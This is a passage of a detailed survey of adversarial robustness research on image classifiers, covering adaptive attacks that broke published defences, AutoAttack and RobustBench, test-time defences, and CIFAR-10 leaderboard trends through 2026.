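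Sometimes the designers had stopped an ordinary attack too early. Adversarial logit pairing trains a model to give similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. Its designers, including the 2017 contest organisers Kurakin and Goodfellow, reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that the released code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and that running it for 100 steps was much more effective. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The designers accepted this result but said that their own figure came from different models, which they had not released. Outsiders therefore could not check the 27.9%.

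Outside evaluations can also be wrong. The table lists stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops units from each layer, at 0%. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) showed that this attack had broken a faulty copy of the defence. The original averages its output over many runs. When Carlini rebuilt it, he left out that step and then changed another setting to restore the clean accuracy. The correct version withstood the 2018 attack, so the defence's original claim stood.

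Dhillon, a designer of the defence, and Carlini, its attacker, then looked for signs of gradient masking. Images made to fool the undefended network also fooled the defended one 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack did. They therefore ran the real defence in the forward pass and used the undefended network's gradients in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The original finding that the defence fails was correct, but the evidence for it was wrong and went uncorrected for two years. Dhillon and Carlini note that the error was found only because the code for both papers was public.

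### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

After these failures, more designers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines on how to do it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 newer defences. They lowered the accuracy of 11. For the other two, they measured how large a change was needed to fool the model, and found that it was about as small as for an undefended model. The designers of 12 of the 13 defences confirmed the results.

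They chose 13 defences that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading conferences, had accepted, and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If two defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported every defence they selected, so they did not hide any that survived. Because they selected for variety, the result doesn't show what share of all published defences would fail.

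Tramèr and colleagues write that nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, compared with a third of those in the 2018 study and almost none in 2017. This slightly overstates the number, since their notes on the individual cases describe four of the 13 papers as lacking such a test. Most of the designers had still tried and failed to break their own defences, which outsiders then broke with techniques that were already well known.

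### k-Winners-Take-All

This defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, and k is 2, the layer passes on 0.90 and 0.80. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third output to 0.81, the layer passes on the third output instead of the second, and the rest of the network receives a quite different signal.

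With thousands of such switches, the loss becomes a series of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the jumps, so PGD cannot rely on it to find adversarial examples. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training. They also ran transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because transfer attacks often fail when two networks differ internally, even if they have the same design.

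Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 and saw the loss fluctuate without steadily improving. They concluded that they needed the average gradient over a wider area, which they estimated at each step from how the loss changed under 20,000 random perturbations of the image. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy had fallen from 50.0% to 0.16%. Ordinary adversarial training gives a network of the same design more than 40% accuracy under attack, so this defence made the model less robust.

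The attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per image, a thousand times the limit AttackBench later set for comparing standard attacks. A benchmark with a tight computing limit could therefore give this defence a high score.

### A new training loss

Another of the 13 defences changes how the network learns. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. This defence instead assigns each class i a fixed target point μᵢ. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and training pulls that list towards the target for the correct class y:

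L = ½ · ‖g(x) − μ_y‖²

The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest target. Its designers tested it with PGD and other standard attacks, which still used cross-entropy, with the negative squared distances to the targets as logits. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap that wide, the probabilities round to 0 and 1 and the gradient vanishes.

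As a quick check, they divided the logits by a constant. This doesn't change which class the network chooses, so it should not help a working attack, but accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. The scale of the logits had evidently been weakening the attack. They then replaced the cross-entropy loss with the distance to a wrong class's target. For each wrong class t, they searched for an allowed change to the input that brought the network's output g(x′) as close as possible to the target μₜ, minimising ‖g(x′) − μₜ‖². Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

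### When a perfect search still fails

In both cases, the attack failed because it could not find the maximum of its loss. An attack can also fail after finding the maximum, if a higher loss doesn't bring the model closer to a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent.

One of the 13 defences shows how this happens. It trains a separate detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. If hᵢ(x′) is the score for class i and y is the correct class, the designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes:

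L = max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′)

Suppose a model gives an image of a cat a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the attack's loss is the "dog" score. A change that raises both scores by 4 increases the loss from 3 to 7, but the model still classifies the image as a cat. Another change might lower the "cat" score to 2 and leave "dog" at 3. The model would then misclassify the image, but the loss would stay at 3. An attack could therefore find the highest possible loss and still return a correctly classified image.

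Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class t and maximised its lead over all the others:

Lₜ = hₜ(x′) − max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x′)

In the example, raising both scores leaves this value at −2, while lowering "cat" to 2 takes it to +1. The value is positive exactly when the model answers "dog". They repeated the attack for every wrong class and kept the best result for each image. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below ordinary adversarial training. They doubt it would fall much further, partly because doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point.

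### Why designers' own tests fail

A designer has to rule out every attack the threat model allows, while an outsider has to find only one that works. Designers also have little incentive to test their own defences thoroughly. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) points out that someone who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. Strong attacks also take a lot of time, so he argues that few designers will attempt them, though he doesn't accuse designers of cheating.

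Peer review doesn't reliably catch the problem. According to Carlini, each of the three conferences had recently received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, and too few reviewers knew how to check an evaluation. Some papers with weak evaluations were bound to get through by chance.

Many designers also reused attacks that had broken other defences. ME-Net, one of the 13, deletes random pixels from an image and then reconstructs the image. Its designers used BPDA, which had worked on similar defences, but did not average over the random deletions at each step. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, BPDA alone reduced accuracy to 35%, and adding this averaging, known as EOT, reduced it to 15%. In another case, the designers averaged the images from several failed attacks and described the result as an adaptive attack. It did no better than an attack that ignored the defence, although knowledge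 of the defence should have helped.

Other designers stopped testing when an attack failed, without finding out why. One team trained several networks to make different mistakes and combined their predictions. It ran PGD and two close relatives for ten steps each and reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. Running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images. The designers' three attacks were so alike that when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

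Another team reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image plain grey. The team cited its results at different budgets as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. The high accuracy came from an unnecessary chain of operations after the network's output, which made the gradients unstable. Removing that chain and using a better loss reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

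### What a broken defence leaves open

Tramèr and colleagues say that their attacks test the designers' evaluations, and that some of the ideas behind the defences may still have merit. Their results on ME-Net support this. When they attacked its classifier without the reconstruction step, they could not push accuracy below 10% at a budget of 8/255, although the designers had not used adversarial training. An undefended network would normally fall to about zero, so learning from incomplete images seems to have made the network a little more robust, though much less than the designers had claimed.

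The 13 attacks shared some methods, but no single one would have broken every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, and that "no automated tool" can fully evaluate a defence. They argue that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also had some evidence from AutoAttack, a new automatic test that other researchers had run on four of the same defences. It only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors. But AutoAttack only runs a fixed set of attacks, and researchers have since built systems that try to design a new attack for each defence.

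## AutoAttack and RobustBench, 2020 and 2021

Adaptive attacks take skilled people a lot of time, and in 2020 researchers were publishing defences much faster than anyone could attack them by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a quicker first check called AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every model and needs no tuning. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Later that year, they and six colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with rules about which models may enter.

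### A step size that adjusts itself

The first two attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best size varies from model to model. Automatic PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which is long enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. It shortens the steps when progress slows.

With 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. At a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps are 16/255. If only 12 of the first 22 raise the loss, APGD returns to the best image it has found and continues from there with steps of 8/255.

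Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps and restarts for each. With the standard cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, and smaller than the gain from changing the loss. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most reliable version of PGD.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

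If p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y, and z₁, z₂, … are its logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓ z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓ zᵢ

Suppose a model with three classes gives logits of 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, so the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which class the model chooses for any image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the second probability becomes about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format that neural networks normally use. The computer rounds the probabilities to 1, 0 and 0, every term in the formula becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

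Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, then:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

In the example, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100, to 1,000, 800 and 500, leaves it at −200/500 = −0.4. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly, and is positive only when the model misclassifies it. For instance, if the attack lowers the first logit from 10 to 7, the loss rises to −(7 − 8)/(8 − 5), or about +0.33.

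DLR overcomes the gradient masking that very large logits cause. One CIFAR-10 defence in the study had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, which APGD reduced to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with DLR. DLR can't help when the logits' own gradients are useless, as they are in k-Winners-Take-All.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class t above the correct one:

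targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to be different because the third-ranked class may be the target. With the original denominator, the loss for that target would be −(10 − 5)/(10 − 5) = −1, and would stay at −1 however close the attack came to success. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

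### Two attacks of other kinds

The third attack is FAB, which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed to find the smallest change that fools a model. Near the current image, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class c and another class t as if it were flat. The L2 distance to the boundary is then:

distance ≈ |z_t − z_c| / ‖∇ₓ z_t − ∇ₓ z_c‖₂

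FAB moves to this boundary while staying as close as it can to the original image. Once the model gives a wrong answer, FAB goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats the process, which usually finds smaller and smaller changes. It needs no step size, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the fraction unchanged because it scales the top and bottom equally. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within the budget.

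The fourth is Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a black-box method based on random search. For an L∞ budget, it covers the image with random vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a random square and shifts each colour channel in it up or down to the edge of the budget. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the others shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so a defence can't stop it by hiding gradients.

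AutoAttack runs the four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. A tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows the first two stages on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the model classified 46 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of these, and APGD with DLR then broke one of the remaining 27, leaving a robust accuracy of 52%. Ordinary PGD from Foolbox had left 58%. An image that survives all four attacks has withstood up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries from Square Attack.

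### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, mostly from leading conferences. The measured robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them. The median drop was about four percentage points, but the drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points above the published figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts.

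These are five of the CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of about 8/255 (robust accuracy, %):

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
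| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| A fixed target point for each class | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On the first two models, the attacks give nearly the same results, except for Square Attack, which is weaker. On the others, the results differ widely. FAB broke no images on k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack did best. Across all 49 models, APGD with DLR was at most 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70, and APGD with cross-entropy up to 89.

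AutoAttack also did well on models that other people had attacked for years. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 challenge network to 44.04%, below the 44.71% that outside entrants had reached by August 2018. It reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network to 93.96%. That network was proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy under attack, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 test images.

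In nine tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged the gradients over 20 runs at each step. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. For ME-Net with adversarial training, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

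The 49 models are not a random sample of published defences, because several research groups did not reply or could not supply a model or code. Groups that share their models may well have tested them more carefully than those that don't. Some of the published figures also came from only part of the test set.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench began as AutoAttack's leaderboard. By late 2021 it covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under the L∞ and L2 budgets described earlier. It also ranked models on common corruptions such as fog and blur. These rankings involved no attacker, and the score was ordinary accuracy averaged over types and strengths of corruption. Of the 127 entries, 63 were for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget and only six were for ImageNet models under attack.

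To keep the standard test reliable, Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- **Useful gradients.** The model's gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general. This excludes defences that round pixel values, such as thermometer encoding. BPDA can attack them, but only with an approximation that suits the defence.
- **Deterministic output.** The same image must always get the same answer. Averaging gradients over many runs doesn't always overcome randomness. Randomness also changes what robust accuracy means, because a model may be right about an image on one run and wrong on the next.
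- **No optimisation loop at test time.** The model must not search for a better version of the image, or adjust itself, before it answers. Defense-GAN does this. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impossible.

Entrants must also publish a paper and give the organisers the model's weights, at least privately. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. If the weights are missing, an entry can appear temporarily with the label "unverified".

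The scores are easy to reproduce. In four runs with different random seeds, the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model averaged 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Each run took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor. Less robust models take less time because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it.

### The warning flag

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions. k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic, has non-zero gradients and runs no optimisation loop. AutoAttack lowered its score to 18.50%, but more than 10 points of that drop came from Square Attack after the white-box attacks had finished, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the score fell to 7.40%.

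AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable. In 2021 k-Winners-Take-All was the only model with this mark. The warning was justified, but the follow-up attack still overstated the model's robustness. Tramèr's team had already reduced the robust accuracy of a network with the same defence to 0.16%. Because the warning requires Square Attack to succeed where the white-box attacks fail, a defence that stops all four attacks would not trigger it.

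Other warnings tell users when a model breaks the entry rules. AutoAttack's project page dates these automatic checks to September 2021. The warnings don't always work. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that its researchers ran the standard version of AutoAttack on a randomised model and found the warning "easy-to-miss".

The leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. The organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. In 2021 the top entry scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in this column, after its designers added an attack of their own.

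### The model zoo

RobustBench also provides a library of trained models, the model zoo, which held more than 80 by late 2021. Researchers can load any of them with a line or two of code. Before the zoo, they usually tested new attacks on two well-known models per dataset, and there was little left to learn from those. The best attack on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model beat the second-best by only 0.03 points. Testing on dozens of models can show whether a new attack works broadly or only exploits the quirks of one or two.

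The zoo also makes it easier to study other effects of adversarial training. In the tutorial, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 74.4% of images in heavy artificial fog, while three models trained to resist L∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training improved accuracy when averaged over all types of corruption. Croce and colleagues also found that most of the L∞ models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their predicted probabilities implied.

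### Objections to the budget

Some critics accept AutoAttack's results but object to the size of the changes it makes to images. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) trained a simple detector on the frequency patterns of altered images. AutoAttack fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 model on every image at a budget of 8/255, but one version of the detector caught all the altered images. The same version missed about 53% of images altered with DeepFool and 43% of those altered with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's setting is unrealistically strong and may not predict how models perform in practice, especially on larger images, where detection became easier.

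This comparison puts AutoAttack at a disadvantage. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change, which is tiny for an undefended model, whereas APGD and Square Attack may use the whole budget. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and most of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied in 2017 were much weaker against attacks that were. The experiment suggests that real systems might combine a classifier with a detector, but it is weaker evidence that RobustBench's scores are wrong.

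The budget also limits which models the test can compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so the paper used FGSM and PGD as its main test instead. Those weaker attacks spread the scores out, but some of the differences may only reflect how hard each model is for a weak attack to break. A strong attack with a smaller budget would avoid that problem.

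### Standard tests or adaptive ones

Robust ML, an earlier community website at robust-ml.org, listed the claims that designers made for their defences, each with an exact threat model, next to the results of outsiders who had tried to break them. Unlike RobustBench, it ran no standard attack of its own, so it could include defences of any kind but depended on volunteers to attack them. Croce and colleagues call the site a valuable contribution but say that people submitted evaluations too rarely for it to show the state of the field.

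RobustBench's founders argue that a standard test can measure robustness accurately in most cases if the models meet its restrictions. They say adaptive attacks are slow and "cannot be standardized by definition". Tramèr and colleagues hold that each defence needs its own attack. Still, the founders used failures that Tramèr's team had found to help decide which models to exclude, and they ask for adaptive attacks on the models they accept. The two sides disagree mainly about how far to trust a model's score when nobody has designed an attack for that model.

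For ordinary adversarially trained models, the evidence supports the founders' position. AutoAttack's result was within 0.64 points of a mathematical guarantee on one MNIST network, and extra attacks changed the scores of the leading CIFAR-10 entries by only a few hundredths of a point. k-Winners-Take-All supports the other side, because it was eligible under the rules and its standard score was far too high. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) found stronger attacks than AutoAttack for 10 of 24 defences, so a fixed test can miss many weaknesses when the defences are more varied.

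Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, designers can also keep changing a defence until it withstands AutoAttack, even without meaning to exploit the attack's weaknesses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, because the attacker starts only once the design is complete. By the same comparison, AutoAttack is like a test set that everyone has already seen. RobustBench invites outside attacks partly to guard against defences tuned to AutoAttack.

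Adaptive attacks, by contrast, produce scores that are hard to compare, because the scores depend on the attacker's effort as well as the defence. A low score may reflect a weak defence or an unusually persistent attacker, and a defence that nobody has attacked may look better than one that several experts have tried to break. An attacker can also make mistakes, as Carlini did when he tested a faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, and anyone with the model's weights can repeat the test.

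### The defences left out

Croce and Hein's group later tested some of the defences that RobustBench excludes. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, built tailored attacks for nine that clean the image or adjust the model before answering. Every published score was too high. These are five of the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

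| What the defence does at test time | Published robust accuracy | Under the tailored attack | Same model without the defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Adds noise and optimises the image | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Compares the image with other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Passes features through a neural differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
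| Cleans the image by optimising a self-supervised loss | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Four of the nine defences, including the second, third and fourth in the table, made an already robust model worse. This supports the decision to exclude such defences from a standard ranking, where AutoAttack might have placed them high.

The differential-equation defence shows how a standard tool can give misleading results in this setting. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and transferred the resulting images to the full defence. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of the images they transferred were unaltered. In the re-evaluation, the defence's accuracy was 60.9% under this method. Running APGD on every image and transferring the results reduced it to 52.2%.

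The exclusion also has a drawback, because RobustBench has no place for ideas that a researcher might still want to develop. The first defence in the table raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7% without adversarial training, although that is well below its published score and the defence takes 176 times as much computing. The 2022 study calls test-time defences promising despite its results, and says that the benchmark's restrictions may unnecessarily limit research. The founders had acknowledged in 2021 that their rules could bias the field, and promised to relax them once somebody found a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

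Such a test may be less difficult for randomised defences than the rule suggests. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues studied defences that apply a random transformation to each image and found that most had too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD, so a standard attack could have exposed many of them.

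## What rising leaderboard scores show, 2021 to 2026

Among the models that RobustBench accepts, the best CIFAR-10 score at a budget of 8/255 rose by almost eight points between October 2020 and 2024. RobustBench lists these record holders since it began:

| Date | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
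| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 (ICML) | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 (BMVC) | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (ICML) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width. WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, is 16 times as wide as a basic network of its type, and has 267 million weights.

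The March 2021 entry was still first in June of that year, according to *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), and stayed there until 2023. The 2024 record has lasted longer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June 2026, and the newest entries in the table date from 2024. The standstill may reflect the cost of training or a loss of interest as much as the difficulty of the problem.

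### Where the points came from

The record holders changed several things at once, but some other entries differ in only one or two respects. Comparing them gives a rough idea of what each change is worth:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, from Mądry's to the best of 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 44.04% | 58.04% |
| Network, from 34-10 to 70-16 | Training method, no added images | 56.26% | 57.61% |
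| Network, from 28-10 to 70-16 | Training method, one million synthetic images | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| Extra real photographs | WideResNet-70-16, same paper | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 66.10% |
| Newer image generator, fewer images | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 67.31% |

Better training methods brought the largest gain, but most of it came early. TRADES, which won the 2018 contest, had already reached 53.08% on WideResNet-34-10. The 58.04% result dates from 2022, and no later entry using the same network without added images has beaten it.

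A larger network helps little without more training images. It added 1.4 points with no extra images and 3.5 points with a million synthetic ones. Extending the network to 106 layers added only another 0.4 points.

Additional training images raised scores substantially. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists previous best scores of 57.14% without outside data and 65.87% with it. Its entry reached 66.10% with synthetic images, about as high as the best entry with real photographs. Designers can generate as many synthetic images as their budget allows. RobustBench lists the 2024 record as using no extra data despite its 300 million synthetic images, presumably because the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

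The quality of the synthetic images also matters. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images scored almost four points more than one trained with 100 million in 2021. Other details of the training differed too, but *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) ran a more controlled test. It sorted six million synthetic images by how closely they resembled real ones, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with CIFAR-10. The group closest to the real images gave up to four points more robust accuracy than the furthest.

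### A projected ceiling

The 2024 record came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which examined why CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. The team tested whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve it. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, whose output ranged from poor to nearly realistic.

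They then fitted a formula to the networks' losses on test images, a mixture of the loss on unaltered images and the loss under attack. For a given image quality, if N is the number of weights and D the number of training images:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. Better images lower both B and E, so the team could also estimate the result for a generator whose images matched the real ones perfectly.

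The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images. With good synthetic images, both should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times as much computing, the network should be about three times as large and the number of images about 3.3 times as high. By this formula, the WideResNet-70-16 that held the record in early 2023 was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it scored 71.59%, almost a point more than the WideResNet. Their 73.71% result used more computing.

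However, the ceiling under the formula is about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. Getting close to it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The record network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

The exact ceiling is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments that produced it. The estimate also applies to one type of network and one training method, and a better method could change the curve. The study gives stronger evidence that scaling up the existing approach is an impractical way to make large gains.

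### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attack had made some test images impossible to classify correctly. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the altered versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals.

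On average, the people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If all of the other 7,371 images were also classified correctly, accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. An altered image of a horse, for example, might now look like some other animal.

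A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, although it is meant to be too small to do so. The pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that also mislead people. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The corrected score cannot be compared with those of other entries. AutoAttack creates different images for each network, so each would have its own set of invalid ones. The team also looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people from the research team are a small sample.

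The human result of 90.46% is close to the ceiling the formula predicts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people saw images made to fool one particular network, and attacks on a more robust network might mislead people more often.

### A new record that did not hold

In June 2024, a method called MeanSparse seemed to improve on the record. It takes a trained network and adds a step that removes small deviations of internal values from their average. AutoAttack gave the record network 75.28% with this step. But an attack that used BPDA to get a useful gradient through the step lowered the score to 73.10%, less than the network had scored without MeanSparse. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table and its CIFAR-100 table show the same pattern for other networks:

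| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, attack using BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, late 2023 record | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, top entry | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The apparent gains therefore probably came from gradient masking, which AutoAttack's warning flag did not catch. The 2024 record still kept first place because RobustBench ranks entries by their best known robust accuracy. Readers can still take a figure from the wrong column, however. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) did so when it named MeanSparse the most robust model at 75.28%.

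A larger drop occurred in a 2021 entry, which added a neural differential equation to the network that held the record at the time. The modified network scored 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than any adversarially trained entry would score until 2024. Adversarial images computed on the original network lowered this to 64.20%, more than two points below the original network's own score. RobustBench flags the entry as potentially unreliable.

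### Unequal entries

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better training method. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, point out that the networks, training schedules and data on public leaderboards vary too much to isolate the effect of the method. RobustBench's results support this. One method from 2021 ranks 37th with a small network and 12th with a large one, although both were trained with 100 million synthetic images.

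To compare methods fairly, Pan and Yao trained the same small network, ResNet-18, with 21 methods on CIFAR-10. They used the same schedule and no extra images, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Most were fast methods, which use a single gradient step instead of the usual ten or so to make each training example.

The five best methods scored between 49.73% and 50.49% under AutoAttack. Ordinary PGD training came first, at 50.49%, when the network's weights were averaged over the course of training. Without averaging it scored 44.33%, so this general training technique made far more difference than the choice among the five best methods. LIET, a fast method that Pan and Yao helped develop, reached 49.99% in 37% of the winner's training time.

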